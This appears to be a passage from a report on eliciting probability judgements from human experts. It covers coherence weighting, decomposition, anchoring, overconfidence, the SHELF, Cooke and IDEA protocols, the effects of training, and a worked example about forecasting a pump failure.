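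Collins and colleagues reanalysed two earlier sets of experiments to find out when weighting works. They adjusted everyone's answers first, so any further improvement came from the weights. In one set, by Karvetski and colleagues, 58 psychology students judged related statements on 60 topics, such as the moon landing. In the best case, weighting reduced the average absolute error by 21.4% compared with an equal-weighted average.

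That figure is probably optimistic. It is the best result from many combinations of formula, β and group size, and it comes from simulated groups of 100 that the researchers drew, with repeats, from about 30 real students. But the direction of the effect was consistent. When the weights came from answers on the same topic, every formula beat equal weighting in all 1,000 simulated groups of 27 or more.

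Weighting worked better when related statements were far apart in the questionnaire than when they were together. A student who sees the statements about Armstrong and Aldrin side by side can give consistent probabilities without knowing who landed first. When dozens of other questions separate the statements, people who don't know the answer find it hard to stay consistent, while someone who knows it was Armstrong will give 1, 0 and 1 without thinking about the rules of probability. Coherence across widely separated statements therefore helps to identify the people who know the answer.

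The other set of experiments, with 2,858 participants, connected coherence and accuracy differently. Participants read about an island with two species of turtle and received some probabilities about the turtles' genes, from which they could calculate the rest by Bayes' theorem. Weighting reduced the error by up to 38.0%. But the correct answers were the ones that followed from the given numbers, so anyone whose answers were coherent with those numbers was also accurate. The result shows that weighting can identify people who did the calculation correctly, though it provides little evidence about forecasts of uncertain events.

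### When weighting makes forecasts worse

Weighting strongly by coherence is risky because it can give a large share of the decision to someone who is coherent for the wrong reason. In the turtle experiments, four people answered 0.5 to every question, and their answers happened to be coherent but were wrong by about 0.25 on average. With β = 100, accuracy in one condition got worse as the simulated groups grew from 25 to 100 members, because larger groups were more likely to include one of these people. The weighted average was still more accurate than the equal-weighted one.

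People who are certain of a false answer pose a similar problem. Someone who is sure that Aldrin was first on the moon gives 0, 1 and 1, which is as coherent as the correct answer. In the general-knowledge task, a higher β reduced the average error but also slightly reduced the proportion of groups that improved, because the occasional confident mistake greatly increased a group's error. Collins and colleagues generally prefer the exponential formula because it allows a milder weighting.

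Coherence on one topic also predicted accuracy on another poorly. When Collins and colleagues weighted the students by their coherence on the other 59 topics, the benefit was small and erratic if related statements were far apart, and the size of the error barely changed if they came together. Fan and colleagues likewise found that weighting helped more on the questions they had used to set the weights than on unrelated ones.

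The turtle experiments were an exception. People who were coherent on one type of probability tended to be accurate on the other, presumably because both needed the same understanding of Bayes' theorem. The poker questions also resembled one another closely. But someone who knows about the moon landing may know nothing about the next topic on the list, and an engineer may understand pumps but not the electricity supply. An analyst who wants to weight a panel's members by coherence should therefore measure coherence separately for each subject, and check for people who have answered 0.5 throughout.

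## What can be done about incoherence while experts are being questioned?

Adjusting and weighting start from answers that experts have already given. Before either step, an interviewer has to decide which questions to ask, in what order and form, and whether to tell an expert that two answers conflict. These decisions affect how coherent the answers are and how much the analyst can learn from any remaining conflicts.

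### Asking for the parts and calculating the whole

An interviewer can avoid many contradictions by asking only for simple probabilities and calculating the compound ones from them, a method called decomposition. Wright and colleagues give the example of drawing two aces in a row from a pack of cards. Most people can work out that the chance of an ace is 4/52 on the first draw and 3/51 on the second if the first was an ace, but few could guess that the chance of both is about 0.0045. Incoherence mostly appears when people combine or revise probabilities, so it seems sensible to have a computer combine them.

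Calculating a compound event's probability from an expert's simple and conditional probabilities ensures coherence, because the expert never states a number that could conflict with the result, but it may not make the forecast more accurate. In *The consistency, coherence and calibration of holistic, decomposed and recomposed judgemental probability*, Wright, Saunders and Ayton (1988) asked 36 students to forecast real events, such as whether the pound would fall below one dollar in the next two months. The students judged compound events directly and also gave the simple and conditional probabilities that the researchers needed to calculate them. The calculated forecasts were no better calibrated than the direct ones, and no better at separating events that happened from events that didn't. The students also did about as well on compound events as on simple ones, which is evidence against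 the idea that simple probabilities are easier to judge.

Errors in the component judgements carry into the calculated result. As in the earlier example of a ten-step process, independent errors partly cancel, but errors in one direction build up. If a plan has four steps, each with an underlying probability of 0.8 once the previous one has succeeded, and an expert overstates every step by 0.05, the calculated probability of success is 0.52 instead of 0.41. *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition* derives a general formula for the random part of the error, which depends on the characteristics of the component judgements.

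Whether decomposition helps therefore depends on the errors in the parts. The table uses the Bayesian sampler's formula with d = 0.1, which lowers an average judgement of 0.8 to 0.74 and raises one of 0.3 to 0.34.

| Underlying parts | Underlying whole | Calculated from the judged parts | Judged directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four steps of 0.8 | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| Two steps of 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.17 |

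With four likely steps, the direct judgement is much closer. With two unlikely ones, the calculation is closer.

Wright and colleagues suggest another explanation for the disappointing 1988 result. The researchers chose the parts, and the students may have thought about the problem differently. Wright and colleagues recommend letting experts break a problem down in their own way. Decomposition worked for the aces because anyone can count the cards, but an engineer who has seen a dozen pump failures may know how often they stopped the plant without having any opinion about the separate steps.

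### Asking for the same quantity by two routes

An interviewer who asks only for the parts will never find out that the expert would have given a different answer for the whole. Brown and Lindley describe this as a naive but fairly common way to handle incoherence. The analyst takes no more judgements than the model needs, so the problem "never surfaces". Other analysts ask for extra judgements but decide in advance which ones take precedence and change the rest to match. For example, they may always prefer a choice calculated from a decision tree to one the person made directly.

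Brown and Lindley illustrate the alternative with a US defence official who had to estimate how many Soviet soldiers were under arms in Eastern Europe in November 1977. The official could start from the number of installations, from a thorough study of March 1976 plus growth since then, or from a reliable figure for one sector of Poland divided by that sector's share of the total. These routes gave quite different probability distributions and implied different defence decisions. If the official had used only one, the estimate would have looked much more certain than it was.

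Some methods of questioning ask for many redundant judgements. Cooke and Goossens (1999), in *Procedures Guide for Structured Expert Judgment*, describe paired comparisons, in which experts say which of two items ranks higher on some criterion. Comparing each of 20 items with every other takes 190 judgements, although 19 would be enough to link them all in a single order. The extra judgements can reveal that an expert thinks a pump is more likely to fail than a valve, the valve more likely than a sensor, and the sensor more likely than the pump.

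Asking for the same probability by a second route is a weaker check if the first answer influences the second. O'Hagan (2019), in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, asked people on training courses for the probabilities that the 2011 census counted more than 8 million Muslims in England and Wales and that it counted more than 2 million. About 90 people answered in each order. Those who saw the 8 million question first gave higher probabilities, on average, to both. This effect, in which later judgements stay near the first number, is called anchoring. Interviewers can reduce it by putting unrelated questions between the two routes, as Karvetski and colleagues did in some of their questionnaires.

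### Showing the contradiction or leaving it alone

When two routes to the same probability give different answers, the interviewer can point out the conflict and ask for a revision, or keep both answers and model them as noisy readings. The best reason to point out the conflict is that only the expert can say whether they misread a question. If an engineer took "pump failure" to mean a failure with no other fault, no formula can recover their answer to the intended question. The expert may also realise that one question reminded them of something relevant that the other did not.

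Experts who are told that their answers are incoherent may fix them by arithmetic, without rethinking their judgements. The rain forecaster who gave 0.4, 0.8 and 0.2 could change 0.2 to 0.32, the product of the other two. The answers would then be coherent, but we would lose the forecaster's direct opinion about rain on both days and the evidence of how noisy the answers were.

The analyst can use that evidence to make a rough estimate of the size of the forecaster's errors. If the three errors are independent and each has a standard deviation of σ, the gap between the direct and calculated answers has a standard deviation of about 1.34σ. The observed gap of 0.12 therefore suggests a σ of about 0.09. An estimate from a single gap is very unreliable, but ten or more similar checks on the same forecaster would give a useful one. Forcing the forecaster to revise reduces the gap to zero, which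 makes them look perfectly precise. Forcing every member of a panel to revise also makes them all look equally coherent, so the analyst can no longer weight them by coherence.

Wright and colleagues argue that when nobody can check forecasts against outcomes, all an analyst can do is make sure the forecasts are coherent. But the original inconsistencies are most useful in these same cases, because the analyst has few other signs of the expert's reliability.

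Brown and Lindley mention a compromise that Novick and Lindley developed for utilities, which are numerical values for how good each outcome would be. When two methods of questioning gave different utility curves, Novick and Lindley fitted a third curve between them and asked the person whether it seemed plausible. An interviewer could do the same with probabilities, although the proposed figure might anchor the expert's answer. Whichever method the interviewer uses, keeping the first answers takes almost no effort and lets the analyst use both the original and the revised judgements.

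### Probabilities, odds, ratios and ranges

Whether experts answer in probabilities or odds also matters. In the 1988 study, 29 of the 36 students were better calibrated when they gave probabilities than when they gave odds, and they were generally more coherent too. Wright and colleagues concluded that untrained forecasters should use probabilities. People who bet regularly might do better with odds, which they are used to. An analyst can still convert the answers to log-odds afterwards, which may be a better scale for modelling errors.

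Asking experts for ratios prevents some kinds of incoherence. If an expert says that cause A is twice as likely as B, and B three times as likely as C, and those are the only possible causes, their probabilities must be 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Probabilities calculated this way always add up to 1, so subadditivity can't appear, but the ratios may still be wrong. Asking for the ratio of A to C as well tests whether the expert's ratios are consistent, because it should be 6. Fan and colleagues found that the choice between ratio and direct questions can also affect how much coherence weighting helps.

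For events that can happen many times, Cooke and Goossens recommend asking about frequencies. An interviewer might describe a million motor-driven pumps and ask how many would fail within 1,000 hours of continuous service. Cooke and Goossens object to asking how uncertain someone is about a probability, because no one could later observe a degree of belief. A frequency question isn't much help with an event that can happen only once, such as a particular election.

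People asked for the probabilities of ready-made categories tend to spread their probability too evenly across them. O'Hagan asked participants on one course how many medals China would win at the next summer Olympics. The category "less than 60" received an average probability of 0.077. When other participants saw it split into "50 to 59" and "less than 50", the two categories received 0.104 in total. The sample was small, but the difference was in the direction of subadditivity. An interviewer can avoid this problem by fixing the probabilities and letting the expert choose the boundaries, for example by asking for the median, the value that the true number is equally likely to fall above or below.

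An analyst can use experts' ranges to estimate the noise level that a reconciliation formula needs. If the errors are normally distributed, the standard deviation is the width of a 50% range divided by 1.35. But experts' ranges tend to be too narrow. O'Hagan reports that in some studies as few as 65% of people's 95% ranges contained the true value. For normal errors, this would mean that the real standard deviation was about 2.1 times the one implied by the ranges, so an analyst who trusted them would overstate the precision (the inverse of the variance) more than fourfold.

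O'Hagan gives several possible reasons for overconfidence. People who start with a best estimate may not move far enough away from it, and experts may feel that a narrow range makes them look more expert. Some of the apparent overconfidence may also come from researchers choosing questions with surprising answers.

People also find it hard to imagine a 5% chance of being wrong. O'Hagan asked course participants to plan a taxi journey to Heathrow that normally takes 33 minutes. Some first gave a time they were 95% confident of beating, and others a time they were "almost sure" of beating. Both groups gave an average of about 90 minutes. When they then answered the other question, those who had started with 95% raised their figure and those who had started with "almost sure" lowered it. They evidently knew that the two times should differ, but not by how much. This was again a single small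 sample, but the result is a reason to prefer 50% ranges, which don't depend on judging rare events.

### What the established protocols do

SHELF (the Sheffield Elicitation Framework) provides templates, guidance and software for eliciting probability distributions from a group of experts. Each expert privately writes down the lowest and highest plausible values of a quantity, then a median, then quartiles, which divide the possibilities into four equally likely parts. The facilitator challenges these answers, for example by asking how the expert would react to a report that the true value lay just outside the range. The experts then see each other's answers, discuss them, and agree on what a rational impartial observer would believe.

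SHELF handles most inconsistencies through discussion. At the end, the facilitator may ask the group for three probabilities and fit a curve with only two adjustable parameters, which rarely matches all three exactly. The experts look at the mismatch and can revise their answers. *Uncertain Judgements* (O'Hagan, Buck and colleagues, 2006) discusses this use of surplus judgements under the name "overfitting".

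Contradictions are harder to spot when experts judge three or more related quantities. In SHELF, the facilitator can ask how likely it is that two quantities will both be above their medians or both below. If the experts answer 0.9 for X and Y and 0.9 for Y and Z, their answer for X and Z must be at least 0.8 to be coherent, which few experts would notice. If it is lower, the facilitator has to help them reconcile the answers. For proportions that must sum to 1, however, the facilitator elicits each one separately and the software finds the closest coherent distribution, so the experts don't have to revise their answers.

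O'Hagan's own case study shows why it matters to record the experts' reasons. Five experts judged how the rate of long-term illness among people aged 85 and over in the UK would change by 2035. The group gave a probability of 0.2 to an increase of more than 4%, although only one member had privately given it less than 0.25. The facilitator questioned the figure and the experts had reasons for keeping it, but nobody wrote those reasons down. O'Hagan admits that a reader will wonder whether the figure is defensible.

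In Roger Cooke's classical model, the analyst measures experts' performance instead of negotiating with them. The experts answer separately, usually giving a median and a 90% range for each quantity. Some questions are "seed" questions, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon know. If an expert answers 20 of these, about two true values should fall outside the 90% ranges. Three or four would be no cause for concern, but ten would suggest that the ranges are much too narrow. The analyst gives more weight to experts whose ranges are reliable and narrow, and can give poor performers none.

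The model leaves contradictions between an expert's answers mostly untouched. *TU Delft expert judgment data base* (Cooke and Goossens, 2008) suggests replying "You are the expert, not me" when an expert asks whether an answer looks all right. In 27 of the 45 panels it reviews, the weighted combination scored better than both an equal-weighted one and the best single expert. However, those scores came from the same seed questions that set the weights. O'Hagan cites later analyses that set the weights on some seed questions and tested them on the others, and performance weighting still did better than equal weighting.

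The IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) combines private answers with discussion. According to Methods Blog's *Who to Trust?* (2018), a diverse group of experts first clarifies what each question means, and each member then answers privately. For the probability of an event, they give a lower and an upper bound before their best estimate. They then discuss the results and answer again privately, and the analyst combines the second answers mathematically. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, found that the discussion removed ambiguities in the wording and improved the judgements, and that the combined answers almost always beat those of individuals. Agreeing on what each question means should prevent conflicting answers caused by misreading, but it doesn't make an expert's answers to several questions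 consistent.

O'Hagan says nobody can yet tell which protocol is most accurate. A proper comparison would need many real experts, assigned at random to different protocols, and enough questions whose answers later became known.

### Does training help?

All three approaches include some training. In the nuclear safety studies that Cooke and Goossens helped to run, training typically lasted two days and included practice questions and an explanation of the scoring. Written instructions alone may not be enough. When the European Food Safety Authority first tried a questionnaire version by email, the answers showed that experts had either not read the detailed instructions or not understood them. That failure led to an online course for experts. *Online training courses on Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (Sahlin and colleagues, 2024) describes the authority's own training programme.

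Researchers have measured the effects of training less often. The best evidence on coherence is Mandel's study of intelligence analysts, whose judgements became more coherent after brief instruction. Mandel tested them immediately afterwards, so the study doesn't show how long the improvement lasted. Welton Chang and colleagues reported in 2016 that less than an hour of training improved accuracy, measured by Brier scores, by 6% to 11% over four years of forecasting tournaments. That training covered several forecasting skills, so better coherence may have contributed little to the gain.

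Experience seems to help much less when people don't pay attention to results. Wright and colleagues cite a study in which blackjack dealers, despite seeing thousands of hands a week, were no better calibrated than other people about how often certain hands occur. Weather forecasters, by contrast, have users who rely on their forecasts and suggest improvements.

### A procedure for three related forecasts

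Suppose an analyst asks a plant's engineer how likely it is that a pump will fail next year and shut down the plant. The analyst also asks how likely the pump is to fail at all, and how likely a shutdown is if it does. The numbers below are invented.

1. The analyst defines the events in writing. "Failure" means that the pump stops for more than an hour, whether or not anything else goes wrong. "Shutdown" means that production stops within a day of a failure.
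2. The engineer practises on a similar set of questions about different equipment.
3. The analyst asks for the probability of a failure that causes a shutdown. Unrelated questions follow, then the probability of a failure, then more unrelated questions, then the probability of a shutdown given a failure. The compound question comes first so that the engineer can't answer it by multiplying.
4. For each answer, the engineer also gives a range that would probably contain half of their answers if they could forget this one and answer afresh. This is a difficult thing to imagine, so the analyst treats the ranges as rough.
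5. The analyst saves these answers before saying anything about them, then compares the two routes. The engineer's direct answer is 0.10, but the parts imply 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.18. Given the stated ranges, and assuming independent errors, the gap of 0.08 is about one standard deviation, so noise could explain it. A gap of three standard deviations would have suggested a misunderstanding.
6. The analyst shows the engineer both figures and asks whether either question brought to mind something that the other did not, without suggesting which number to change. The engineer says that the last question made them picture a serious breakdown, whereas the standby pump would cover most failures, and lowers 0.60 to 0.45. If the engineer had no such reason, the first answers would stand.
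7. The analyst reconciles both the original and the revised answers by least squares, using the ranges to set the weights.

| What the analyst records | Failure and shutdown | Failure | Shutdown if the pump fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 50% range | 0.07 to 0.13 | 0.25 to 0.35 | 0.50 to 0.70 |
| First answers, reconciled | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| Answer after discussion | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
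| Revised answers, reconciled | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.40 |

The analyst also records the exact wording and order of the questions, and the engineer's reason for the change. The manager receives 0.11 as the main estimate, along with the 0.13 from the first answers. The analyst files the original gap of 0.08 with the engineer's other checks, where it can help to estimate how noisy the engineer's answers usually are.
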